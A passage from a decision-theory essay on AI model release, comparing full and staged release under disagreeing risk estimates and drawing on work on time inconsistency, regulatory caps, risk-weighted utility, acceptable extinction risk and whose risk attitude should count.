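A mild penalty for spread raises the test's value to the developer, but a stronger one lowers it. Without the test, the developer would choose full release up to *k* = 0.10. Full release has a standard deviation of 15.35, so the test reduces the spread. Above *k* = 0.10, the developer would choose staged release, which has a standard deviation of only 1.535, so the test increases the spread. Once *k* passes about 0.29, the test is worth less to this developer than to one who ignores spread.

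The worst-case rule gives the oddest result, because under it the test is worth nothing. Staged release guarantees at least 2 units without the test, and the guarantee is no higher with it, since the answer might be 4%. Under minimax regret the test is worth a great deal, because it removes the risk of choosing staged release when full release would have been worth 13.1 units more.

Waiting might use up part of the AI model's useful life instead of carrying a fixed fee. If waiting reduced benefits and dangers in the same proportion, the expected-value developer would give up 48% of that life for the answer, and the developer with *k* = 0.5 would give up 54%. A dislike of disagreement can therefore make a developer more or less willing to wait, depending on whether waiting carries a fixed fee or shortens the model's useful life.

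### Keeping the choice open

Information is worth more when the developer can still act on it. Suppose people will use the AI model for two years, with half the benefit and half the danger in each year, and the test result arrives after the first year whatever the developer does. Once the developer knows the result, the best choices for the second year average 5.75.

| Plan | Average over two years |
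|---|---|
| Full release, which the developer can withdraw | 8.75 |
| Full release, which it cannot withdraw | 6 |
| Staged release, then the best option | 8.05 |
| Holding back, then the best option | 5.75 |

A developer that can withdraw a full release should release fully at once and withdraw if new evidence is unfavorable. If it can't withdraw the release, perhaps because attackers will have copied the AI model, it is better to start with a staged release. Irreversibility alone changes the decision here, without any penalty for spread.

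*Metis AI* (2026) traces this idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 described the "quasi-option value" of being able to change course as information arrives. It adds that standard expected-value calculations underweight this value because they treat the decision as a single event. That is a fair criticism of how people often use the rule, but averaging does not cause the problem. The table uses only averages, and staged release comes out ahead because the table compares plans instead of one-off choices.

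*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, warns against calling every sequence of steps an option. Drawing on work by Adner and Levinthal, it lists three conditions for an option: a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a real decision still to make. A staged release can fail each of them. The developer may lack the power to stop wider use, the trial itself may cause the catastrophe, or managers may have already decided to widen access whatever the trial shows.

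Waiting can also be the dangerous choice. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which a planner can cut carbon emissions now or wait to learn how sensitive the climate is. Waiting can be best if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a nearby tipping point favour early action. Waiting in this exercise means continuing to emit, so it is more like a staged release, where the developer is exposed to the danger while it learns, than like holding the model back.

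### Plans that the evidence overturns

A developer who penalizes spread may abandon its plan when evidence arrives, as the example of the two safeguards showed. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Equilibrium for regular-singular control under mean-variance criterion* (2026) lists variance penalties among the known causes of the problem, along with some ways of discounting the future and of distorting probabilities.

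Czichowsky (2012), in *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time*, explains the cause with a standard formula:

*variance today = average variance remaining after the news + variance between the averages that follow different news*

Today the developer wants to reduce both terms. Once the news arrives, the second term disappears, because the developer no longer needs to guard against what the news might be.

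Suppose a trial will show whether the right risk estimate is among the two lower ones or the two higher ones. The natural plan is to move to full release after good news and keep the release staged after bad news. This plan is worth 19, 15, 5 and 2 under the four estimates, with an average of 10.25 and a variance of 48.7, of which 45.6 comes from the gap between good and bad news. With a variance penalty of strength 0.15, the plan scores 2.9, while keeping the release staged whatever the result scores 4.2. The developer therefore plans to ignore the trial. But if the news is good, full release then scores 16.4 and staged release 5.7, so the developer switches to full release.

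The problem arises partly because the penalty is too strong. Under every estimate, widening the release after good news is at least as good as keeping it staged, so a rule that respects dominance would never have rejected widening. Czichowsky notes that this failure to respect dominance is another explanation for why variance penalties are inconsistent over time.

A weaker penalty doesn't fix every case. The developer who planned to install safeguard A and switched to B after bad news had a penalty strength of 0.3, within the safe range for four estimates. The formula shows why it switched. Safeguard A leaves more variance after the news, an average of 18 compared with 0.5 for B, but it improves the bad-news average and so reduces the variance between good and bad news from 72 to 64. Before the news, the rule counts that reduction in A's favour. Afterwards, it counts only the remaining variance,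 which is larger for A.

### Three repairs

The simplest repair is for the developer to commit to the plan that scores best today, for instance through a contract that specifies which results will lead to wider access. In the safeguard example, it would install A even after bad news. Czichowsky calls this a common approach in finance. Its weakness is that, once the news arrives, people have to carry out a decision they would no longer make.

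Another repair, which the economist Robert Strotz suggested, is to choose only among plans that one will actually follow. Working backwards, the developer foresees that it will install B after bad news, so it stops treating A as available. *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) compares investors who plan this way with investors who commit at the start, and finds that those who plan this way tend to invest more conservatively over long periods. But over short periods, they took noticeably more risk when the penalty was based on large losses instead of variance. Anticipating one's later choices therefore does not always lead to caution.

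A recursive rule changes how the developer scores a plan. The developer first scores what would follow each piece of news, then scores the whole plan by treating those scores as its possible results and applying the same penalty. After bad news, A scores 2.2 and B scores 2.7. The whole plan scores 8.43 with A and 8.76 with B, so the developer prefers B from the start and still prefers it after bad news.

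For rules that use a set of possible weights, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out in 2003 what kind of set makes consistency possible. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) uses their condition, called rectangularity, to restore consistency in a game where a cautious player would otherwise abandon her plan. Roughly, the set must include every combination of an admissible view about which news will arrive and an admissible view about what follows it, which usually means enlarging the set. With *k* = 0.3, the weight on the 4% estimate can rise to 38% under the one-stage rule and 42% under the two-stage rule, so to be consistent the developer must consider some weights that it had previously thought too extreme.

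Some researchers think that not all of these reversals need repair. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) compares its own approach with an argument it quotes from Ghirardato and his co-authors, that consistency over time is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. Evidence can make a bet more or less ambiguous, and forcing someone to ignore that change would restrict her attitude to ambiguity. This is reasonable for a private bet, but a regulator has less freedom to change its mind, because companies invest based on its announced plans and can try to exploit its reversals.

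#### Refusing a free test

The safeguard example also shows the size of the aversion to free information that Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize. The developer scores 9.28 if it installs A without news, but only 8.94 if it expects news and knows that it will switch to B after a bad result. It would therefore give up as much as 0.34 units to prevent the test.

The case depends on the test being of little use. Both safeguards work equally well after good news, and A has the higher average after bad news, so the test never gives an expected-value developer a reason to switch from A. A free test that identifies the right estimate, by contrast, lets the developer pick the best option under every estimate, so any rule that respects dominance accepts it. In the release example, the developer would refuse such a test only if *k* were above about 1.43, far beyond the safe range. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's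 objection therefore applies most strongly to partial evidence, which is what most trials produce.

### An investor who learns

Bäuerle and MacKay give one of the most complete analyses of how a spread-averse person should act while learning. Their investor doesn't know how fast an asset's price tends to grow. In the main numerical example, the rate is either 3% or 9% a year. She starts by giving the two rates equal weight, then revises the weights by Bayes' rule as she watches the price for three months. Bäuerle and MacKay score her plan once, at the start, so she is in effect committed to it.

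An ambiguity-averse investor's best plan is to do what an ambiguity-neutral investor would do, with an adjustment for disagreement. With a single asset, the adjustment provably never increases her investment if she expects to end up richer under higher growth rates, as she did in all the numerical experiments. Learning does not remove her caution. The adjustment was larger when the market behaved differently from the scenario she had thought most likely.

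The disagreement penalty had a fairly modest effect on the final result. Multiplying it by 200 reduced the variance of the investor's final wealth from 0.0056 to 0.0013. Doubling the penalty for ordinary risk, with the disagreement penalty at five times its original value, reduced the variance almost as much, to 0.0014. The disagreement penalty probably had little effect because growth rates explain so little of how a price moves in three months. For a constant investment, disagreement about the rate would account for only about 0.6% of the variance. Results were slightly more sensitive to the disagreement penalty when the investor considered a continuous range of growth rates, which Bäuerle and MacKay suggest is because the true rate is then harder to learn.

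At very high levels of ambiguity aversion, the investor's final wealth fell when the asset did extremely well. Learning did not remove this known defect of penalties that count good surprises as well as bad ones.

The comparison between investing and releasing an AI model has an important limit, because an investor can watch the price of an asset without owning it. A developer can learn some things from laboratory tests, but it may have to give attackers access to the model to learn how they use it.

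### Limits on how far and how fast

A company that learns by expanding a technology may know more than its regulator and care less about the harm, which makes regulation harder. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a policy that works well however the company learns. In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful. The company develops it in steps, learns privately as it does so and can stop at any time, but it can't undo a step. Given the same evidence, the company always wants to develop the technology at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because other people would bear some of the harm.

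The proposed scheme combines a fixed fee for taking part with a hard limit on development. The limit is the level that maximizes the combined value to the company and the regulator on present evidence, and the fee equals what the company would then expect to gain by developing up to that limit. The paper's first theorem is that no other scheme of taxes and limits has a better worst case across all the ways the company might learn.

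Below the limit, the company pays nothing extra for going further, so the fee does not distort its decision to stop. The company is more eager to continue than the regulator, so if the company wants to stop, the regulator should want that too. At the limit, the company must stop however optimistic it has become. The regulator's worst case is therefore that the company learns nothing and goes to the limit, which the regulator had already allowed for.

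Their second theorem describes the worst case without a hard limit, in which bad news arrives just often enough that each stretch without any makes the company slightly more optimistic, and it keeps going. Rare disasters naturally produce this pattern. Expected harm can be unlimited, even when both sides dislike risk, because damage may grow with scale faster than the chance of a mistake shrinks. A constant tax on each step doesn't prevent this, but a steeply rising one can.

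The invented example shows how such optimism arises. Suppose the developer counts a catastrophe as 1,000 units and the regulator counts it as 2,000. The developer prefers full to staged release when the chance of catastrophe is below 1.56%, but the regulator does so only when it is below 0.78%. At today's average of 1.4%, only the developer prefers full release. The regulator would need to see about 37 safe releases, each as dangerous as this one, before it agreed to full release.

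In a third theorem, the limit changes as the regulator itself learns. *Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), develops this by separating learning by doing, which requires more development or deployment, from learning by waiting, which requires only time. The regulator sets a cap for each period and revises it as it gets new evidence. It bases the caps on how it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence.

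These caps give the best worst-case result, whatever the company learns and however strongly its interests favour expansion. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than choose the path itself. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it has either seen something worrying or wants to be able to react to later bad news. Society benefits whenever the company benefits from being cautious, because the company would lose less than society from harm or gain more from success.

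Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, these caps are the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would still want to follow later. Other policies can break down because the company acts strategically to influence future rules, because the regulator learns that some cases it had guarded against are impossible, or because the regulator loses its reasons to follow through as the technology expands.

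Neither paper uses a spread penalty. The regulator averages over the good and bad possibilities and takes the worst case only over what the company might learn or want. This is a strong argument that a regulator can set hard limits on release without being averse to disagreement among risk estimates. The regulator must still choose the weights for the average, and these determine where the limits go.

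Both papers rely heavily on the assumption that development can't be reversed. This fits published AI models and knowledge of how to build them, but it fits less well where a developer hosts the AI model and can cut off access. As the two-year example showed, being able to withdraw a model can make immediate full release the better first step, so a cap that ignores the option to withdraw may be too strict.

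### What a staged release can and cannot reveal

The developer learns even less from a trial without a catastrophe than it would from a safe full release. Such a trial lowers the average risk estimate only from 1.400% to 1.398%.

During a trial, the developer has to learn from smaller events, such as attempts at serious misuse that the safeguards block. Suppose the four estimates predict an average of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 4 such incidents during the trial, and that incidents occur independently. The expected-value developer should widen access after zero or one incident and keep the release staged after two or more. Before the trial's own costs are subtracted, this plan has an expected value of 10.4 units, 4.4 more than immediate full release. At *k* = 0.5, the trial is worth about 3.1 units. The trial provides most of the value of the perfect test, along with some data on how many people attempt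 misuse, which laboratory tests can't provide.

That calculation assumes that the worst danger would produce incidents during the trial. The 4% estimate might instead concern skilled attackers who would hide their interest until full release, in which case it would predict only 0.1 incidents, the same as the most optimistic estimate. A trial without incidents would then *raise* the average chance of catastrophe from 1.4% to 1.57%, enough to change the decision to staged release. Under the earlier assumption, it would have lowered the average to 0.44%. Before a trial starts, the developer should therefore ask each analyst what they expect to see if they are right, because a trial without incidents cannot reassure the most worried analyst if they expected none.

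A restricted version also can't show what people would do with the capabilities the developer has switched off, and carefully chosen users may behave nothing like attackers. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that some side effects appear only after a technology has been widely used for long enough. A large short trial and a small long one may both miss these effects, even if the developer combines the results. In an extension of their theory, going slowly also gives people time to build defences, which matters most if harms become harder to limit as the technology spreads.

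The harm risked during a trial can outweigh the value of what it reveals. The larger ensemble, which includes the 20% estimate, has an average of 5.12%. If a one-year trial would reveal the right estimate in time for the second year, the trial year brings 3 units of benefit and an expected harm of 25.6 times *s*, the share of the danger that remains under the restrictions. If *s* is below about 12%, the benefit exceeds the expected harm even if the developer learns nothing. Between 12% and 29%, only what the developer learns can justify the trial. Above 29%, the developer should withhold the model, because even learning the right estimate would not make up for the trial's expected harm.

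## Whose attitude to risk should count, and how strongly

Two developers can accept the same four risk estimates, give them the same weights and still choose differently because one is more cautious. People can be cautious in at least three ways, and we can infer little about one from evidence about another.

### Three kinds of caution

Someone with a concave utility function values each extra unit of a good thing less than the one before. The developer in the earlier example, who counted a loss of 1,000 as 2,000, was cautious in roughly this way.

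Another kind of caution gives extra weight to worse outcomes, whatever the shape of the utility curve. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a choice between 30 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing, where every unit adds the same amount to utility. Under expected-utility theory, one must take the gamble, which averages 50. Pettigrew thinks most people would still find it permissible to take the 30.

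The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this, called risk-weighted expected utility. It ranks the possible results from worst to best, *x₁* to *x₄*. It starts with the worst result and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well:

*score = x₁ + r(P₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(P₃)(x₃ − x₂) + r(P₄)(x₄ − x₃)*

Here *P₂* is the chance of getting at least *x₂*, and so on. If *r(p) = p*, the score is the ordinary average. If *r(p) = p²*, improvements that are less than certain count for less. Pettigrew's gamble then scores 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the certain 30 is better.

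To use the formula on the invented example, treat each estimate's net value as a possible result with a chance of one quarter. The chances of doing at least as well as the second, third and fourth results are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and their squares are 0.5625, 0.25 and 0.0625:

*full release = −20 + 0.5625 × 30 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.0625 × 4 = −1.63*

*staged release = 2 + 0.5625 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.0625 × 0.4 = 3.84*

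Squaring the chances gives the score the developer would get on average if it drew two estimates at random and had to accept the worse one. This puts 44% of the weight on the 4% estimate and 6% on the 0.1% estimate. The scores are almost the same as with a standard-deviation penalty of *k* = 0.5, but under this rule an improvement never lowers the score. The hospital use, for example, raises the score of staged release from 3.84 to 5.97.

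If *r(p) = pᵃ*, the choice between full and staged release switches at about *a* = 1.17, well below *a* = 2, where the chances are squared.

Applying the formula across estimates is an adaptation, however, because Buchak's theory is about what might actually happen. Full release actually brings 20 units with a chance of 98.6% and −980 with a chance of 1.4%. Squaring the chances then gives −980 + 0.986² × 1,000 = −7.8, and it would do so even if all four analysts had said 1.4%. The table compares the scores of full release:

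| Kind of caution | Four different estimates | All four say 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Larger loss: the catastrophe counts as 2,000 | −8 | −8 |
| Squared chances, applied to what happens | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Squared chances, applied across estimates | −1.63 | 6 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, *k* = 0.5 | −1.67 | 6 |

Only the last two rows show aversion to disagreement, so a survey showing that people are cautious in either of the first two ways would not justify a spread penalty.

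### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The best-known calculations about AI and attitudes to risk use curved utility. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can use an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might end humanity. The longer the planner uses it, the richer people become if they survive, and the less likely they are to survive. The planner should stop when

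*value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly chance of extinction*

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, the right side is 10. The planner should therefore use the AI system until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times what they consume that year.

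How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*. When *γ* = 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When *γ* is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| Curvature, *γ* | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

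If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the condition is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner should not use the AI system at all. With log utility, doubling the estimate cuts the best period of use from 40 years to none. A planner with log utility giving the two estimates equal weight would stop after about seven and a half years, having accepted an 11% chance of extinction. Disagreement between risk estimates therefore matters a great deal here, as it does in a release decision, even though Jones's formula contains no penalty for it.

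In a second version, the planner faces the danger only once, at the start, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is then 35% for near-log utility, 4.9% at *γ* = 2 and 1.9% at *γ* = 3. Even immediate, infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because of the ceiling on utility.

Better medicine raises the acceptable extinction risks much more. If the AI system also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the planner with *γ* = 2 would accept a 29% chance of extinction for 10% growth, and the one with *γ* = 3 would accept 26.5%. The ceiling does not limit the value of longer life, because the planner is trading one risk of death for another.

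Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up" and does not claim to know whether society should stop. The calculations leave out spending on safety and the option of waiting for the danger to fall. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people think the first is worse, and that their view could justify lower limits on risk. The results are most useful for showing how much depends on *γ*, which a developer cannot learn by testing an AI model.

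### Counting years of life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches far more permissive figures by counting years of life instead of consumption. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any person. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when

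*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any *x* below 97%. The result depends on the size of the medical gain. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won, so Bostrom also tries a curved utility function over years of life. He takes a curvature of 0.26 from studies in health economics, within a range of 0.15 to 0.35. In the simple comparison, a curvature of *γ* makes the highest acceptable risk

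*1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ)*

which is 93% at 0.26 but only 30% at 0.9. The people in those studies were presumably thinking about ordinary lifespans, so they provide little evidence about how anyone values the thirteenth century of life.

Curvature also affects how long to wait. In a fuller version of the calculation, people discount the future by 3% a year, life after a successful launch is twice as good, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adding the curvature of 0.26 then lengthens the best delay from nothing to 1.1 years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years if it is 50%. Bostrom generally advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the finished system. He adds that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

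The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that this leaves out his own concern for future generations, and doubts that most people think only about their own wellbeing. Bostrom states the restriction openly and leaves the wider question for later work, but the restriction is why his limits on acceptable risk are so high. If society could wait a generation and then launch safely, future people would get their long lives either way, and only those alive today would lose by waiting. In that case, with ten future people for every living person, all living 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk from launching now falls from 97% to 8.8%, and with a hundred it falls to just under 1%.

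Counting future people can also lead to less caution. When Jones gives the future more weight in the case of infinite consumption, the limit at *γ* = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change the death rate, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it. It rises because future people also gain from longer lives, and Jones compares using AI with never using it. Whether society gives up AI or only postpones it therefore matters more in these calculations than a moderate change in attitude to risk.

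### When holding back is uncertain too

A cautious developer would naturally choose to hold back as long as doing so is worth zero under every estimate. Suppose instead that holding back is worth −16 under the 4% estimate, because attackers soon get dangerous tools from elsewhere and defenders lack the AI model, and still 0 under the other three. Staged release, which reaches the defenders, keeps its earlier values.

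Holding back now averages −4, with a standard deviation of 6.9, more than four times that of staged release. No spread penalty can make it score higher than staged release. Full release also scores higher than holding back until *k* reaches about 1.19, compared with 0.39 when holding back was certain to be worth zero.

The choice can also depend on which spread the developer penalizes. It could measure the spread in total results, meaning how the world turns out, or the spread in the difference its decision makes compared with holding back. Measured as differences, full release is worth 19, 15, 10 and −4, and staged release 5.9, 5.5, 5 and 18. The gap between their averages is still 1.4 units, so the expected-value rule gives the same answer. But the standard deviations are now 8.7 and 5.4, and the penalty strength at which the choice switches rises from 0.10 to 0.43. A developer with *k*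 = 0.2 would therefore choose staged release if it penalized the spread in total results, and full release if it penalized the spread in differences.

For a decision that affects the public, the total outcome seems a better measure than the difference the developer made, because people have to live with the whole outcome, whichever part of it the developer caused. A developer worried about blame may prefer to count only the difference it made, so outsiders have reason to ask which measure it used.

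Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue more broadly that halting technological progress is dangerous. They suppose that each level of technology carries some yearly chance of permanent catastrophe. If progress stops at a level where that chance is above zero, catastrophe is certain eventually. At 0.1% a year, for example, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37%. Faster progress shortens the time spent at dangerous levels if later levels are safer. Curved utility gives some reason to expect later levels to be safer, because richer people lose less by giving up a little consumption and more by dying, so they spend more on safety.

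This is a reasonable argument against stopping all technology for good, but a weak one for releasing a particular AI model. The basic result is about speeding up every technology together, and advancing a dangerous one ahead of the defences against it can increase the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider dangers that come from developing something new. If each step carries its own fixed risk, taking the steps sooner does not reduce the total risk, but refusing to take them does. An AI release looks more like this case when the main danger comes from the release itself.

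### Risk aversion and extinction

Caution favours whichever option avoids the worst outcome, and people may disagree about what that is. Pettigrew uses this to reach a startling conclusion about human extinction. He assumes that the value of a future is the total happiness in it minus the total suffering, and considers four futures:

| Future | Value | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
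| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Preventing extinction makes each of the other three futures more likely by the same factor. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so on average preventing extinction does enormous good.

Squaring the chances reverses this. The happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, while the miserable future's weight roughly doubles, to 1 in 5 million. The miserable future then dominates the score, and making extinction *more* likely raises the score because it makes a long future of misery less likely. With these numbers, the result reverses when the exponent *a* is above about 1.4.

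Pettigrew does not recommend acting on this. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the assumed values or with the idea that only consequences matter, and he remains undecided. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) answer that a cautious person should work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. At any level of caution, it is better to shift a given chance of misery to a good future than to extinction. They also argue that any realistic way of hastening extinction could make a miserable future more likely. Both replies seem right, but a developer who claims to be cautious still has to say which outcome it most wants to avoid. An analyst could also use the same rule to argue for releasing an AI model, if they think withholding it could lead to something worse.

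### Finding a number

A developer could try to set its penalty strength from choices between simple gambles. Someone who takes Pettigrew's certain 30 over an even chance of 100 or nothing gives up 20 units on average to avoid a standard deviation of 50, which implies a *k* of at least 0.4. This figure is not comparable with the minimum of 0.03 from Ellsberg's urns, because Pettigrew's gamble has known odds, so the choice doesn't measure how much a person minds disagreement.

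A function that describes someone's feelings about a coin toss may be useless for chances of one in ten million. In Buchak's formula, preferring the certain 30 to the gamble requires an exponent above 1.74. Many sensible people have that preference, but with an exponent that high, Pettigrew's numbers favour hastening extinction. Few of these people would accept that conclusion because of their choice about the coin toss, and they would be right to reject the inference.

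Surveys of attitudes to ambiguity are closer to the problem. An interviewer can reduce the number of red balls in the known urn until the person no longer prefers it. Suppose one person stops preferring it at 48. If she thinks every mix in the unknown urn is equally likely, her *k* is about 0.07. If she is sure that the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, the possible values of the bet vary much less, and the same answer implies a *k* of 0.33. The interviewer therefore has to find out what she believes about the unknown urn as well as what she prefers. For a release, the interviewer would have to ask people what they believe about the risk estimates, which most of them have never seen.

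Researchers have also measured how sharply utility curves, but the results depend on what people are choosing between. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* gives a measured curvature of around 1.5 for consumption, though this figure is second-hand and only roughly reliable. Bostrom uses 0.26 for years of life. At 1.5, Jones's planner would accept about an 8% chance of extinction, which is between the results for curvatures of 1 and 2. Neither number can be used directly as *k* or *θ*, because both describe attitudes to outcomes rather than to disagreement about the chances of those outcomes.

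Jones's value for a year of life comes from past safety decisions, which involve real stakes. It is based on a value of about $10 million for a "statistical life", which roughly means that people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. This is decent evidence about small, familiar dangers that each person faces separately, but much weaker evidence about a danger that everyone faces together. It provides no evidence about cases where experts disagree.

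To estimate *k* from past decisions, an analyst would need cases with similar average danger but different levels of disagreement. A single decision is hard to interpret. If the developer in the example chose staged release, the analyst might infer a *k* of at least 0.10. But a developer with no aversion to disagreement would make the same choice if it privately thought the average danger was 1.6%, or if it lacked the computing power for a full release.

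These problems favour reporting the penalty strength at which the choice changes and letting people argue about whether theirs is above or below it. In the example, the choice changes at *k* = 0.10, which corresponds to an error of four percentage points in the weight on the 4% estimate. Few board members will have a feeling for *k*, but they may well agree that the weight could be wrong by that much, in which case they do not need an exact *k*.

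### Whose results, and whose caution

The developer collects much of the benefit of a release, and other people would suffer most of the harm. This matters even before anyone asks who is more cautious. Suppose the developer gets half of the benefit in the example and would bear 1% of the loss from a catastrophe:

| | Full release, average | Staged release, average |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own result | 9.86 | 2.99 |
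| Everyone else's result | −3.86 | 1.61 |
| **Total** | **6** | **4.6** |

If the developer considers only its own result, it prefers full release at any *k* below about 50. No plausible amount of caution would change this preference, because the developer is hardly exposed to the danger. Everyone else prefers staged release even with no spread penalty. Asking developers to be more averse to ambiguity therefore does little unless they also count the harm to others.

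Suppose the release decision does penalize disagreement between risk estimates, and only the strength of the penalty is in dispute. One argument for using the developer's own attitude to risk is that somebody has to decide, and the developer knows the AI model best. Society also lets companies take many risks without asking the public how it feels about them. But knowing the AI model is a reason to trust the developer's estimates, and doesn't give the developer special authority over how much disagreement other people should have to tolerate.

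A regulator could use the risk attitude of the median citizen, who has as many people more cautious than her as less cautious. This treats everyone equally. Because the choice between full and staged release switches at a single value of *k*, the median citizen always agrees with the majority. A few people with extreme attitudes cannot change the result, as they could if the regulator averaged everyone's *k*.

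Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. One of their arguments uses two people, Ann and Bob, and two policies:

| Chance | First policy: Ann | First policy: Bob | Second policy: Ann | Second policy: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Small benefit | Large benefit | Large benefit | Small benefit |
| 1% | Small benefit | Nothing | Nothing | Small benefit |
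| 98% | Small benefit | Nothing | Small benefit | Nothing |

Under Buchak's theory, both may prefer the first policy. Ann likes it because it guarantees her a benefit. Bob will probably get nothing under either policy, so he would rather have a chance at the large benefit. If they weight chances by squaring them, they have these preferences whenever the large benefit is worth between 4 and 200 times the small one. Yet both policies have a 1% chance of giving one person a large benefit and the other a small one, and otherwise give one person a small benefit and the other nothing. Someone who doesn't care which of them gets what should therefore find the policies equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that a person's attitude to risk probably does not reflect what is good for her, which gives others less reason to defer to it.

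They make an exception for elected representatives and legal proxies, which seems to cover regulators too. Unlike a private company, a regulator acts on the public's behalf, so it has a reason to use the public's attitude to risk. If so, a spread penalty could be legitimate in a regulator's rule even if the same penalty in a developer's rule would only reflect the developer's taste.

Buchak's view is more cautious. According to Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, she thinks that someone choosing for another person should follow that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. Pettigrew would combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give the cautious ones more weight. In his example, a hiker leading a roped group in bad weather can't consult the others but knows that a few of them would want to turn back. Most people think she should turn back,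 even if the view from the top would be wonderful.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that this takes complaints about too much risk more seriously than complaints about too little, and that Buchak admits the asymmetry looks unprincipled. They think consent explains the hiker's duty better, because she should not expose people to serious harm they haven't agreed to. Consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

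Consent is a suitable test for release decisions because a company that installs an AI model has agreed to some of the risk, while a hospital that criminals attack with the same model has not. Häggström asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, not everyone, before anyone builds superintelligence, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Such a requirement indirectly sets the strength of the penalty. If two-thirds of citizens must favour full release, the deciding voter is more cautious than about two-thirds of the public. Holding such a vote for each AI model is impractical, but a legislature could choose a cautious standard for the same reason.

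A cautious standard can also harm people. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a dangerous launch and more to gain from an early one. Jones's formula implies something similar. At *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half the average amount would accept 10% growth at a 2% yearly chance of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average would refuse it even at 1%. Deferring to the most cautious citizens may therefore mean deferring to those who are best off. This concern is serious when an AI model would bring large medical benefits, and much less serious when the benefits are mostly commercial.

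It is harder to account for the attitudes of people who do not exist yet, because a decision can affect how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child later, whose life is sure to be fairly good. The first child would grow up cautious and so favour the safer choice, while the second would grow up adventurous and favour the gamble. Either way, the child's attitude would count against the parent's decision. A widely used AI model could also change people's attitudes, so a regulator cannot treat those of future citizens as fixed. This hardly matters for the harms in the next few years, which the ransomware estimates describe.

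### Rivals who would release anyway

Developers often face competitors with similar AI models, which makes the release decision matter less to the public but does not change which option is better. Suppose there is a chance *c* that, if the developer does not release fully, a rival will fully release an equally dangerous model with the same benefits. The lead of full release over staged release then shrinks from 1.4 units to 1.4 × (1 − *c*), and the difference in their standard deviations shrinks by the same factor, so the choice still switches at *k* = 0.10. Competition can still change what the developer does, because the rival would take its customers, and the developer may argue that restraint is pointless if a rival will release anyway.

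The argument is stronger if the developer's release would keep a worse product off the market. Suppose the rival's AI model is twice as dangerous, and the rival would release it only if the developer does not release fully. At *k* = 0.2, the developer should choose full release if the chance that the rival would otherwise release is above about 7%. Above 47%, full release also has the smaller spread, so it is the better choice at every penalty strength. These results assume that releasing first stops the rival. A release might instead push the rival to hurry, and a developer that wants to release has an obvious motive to believe that it won't.

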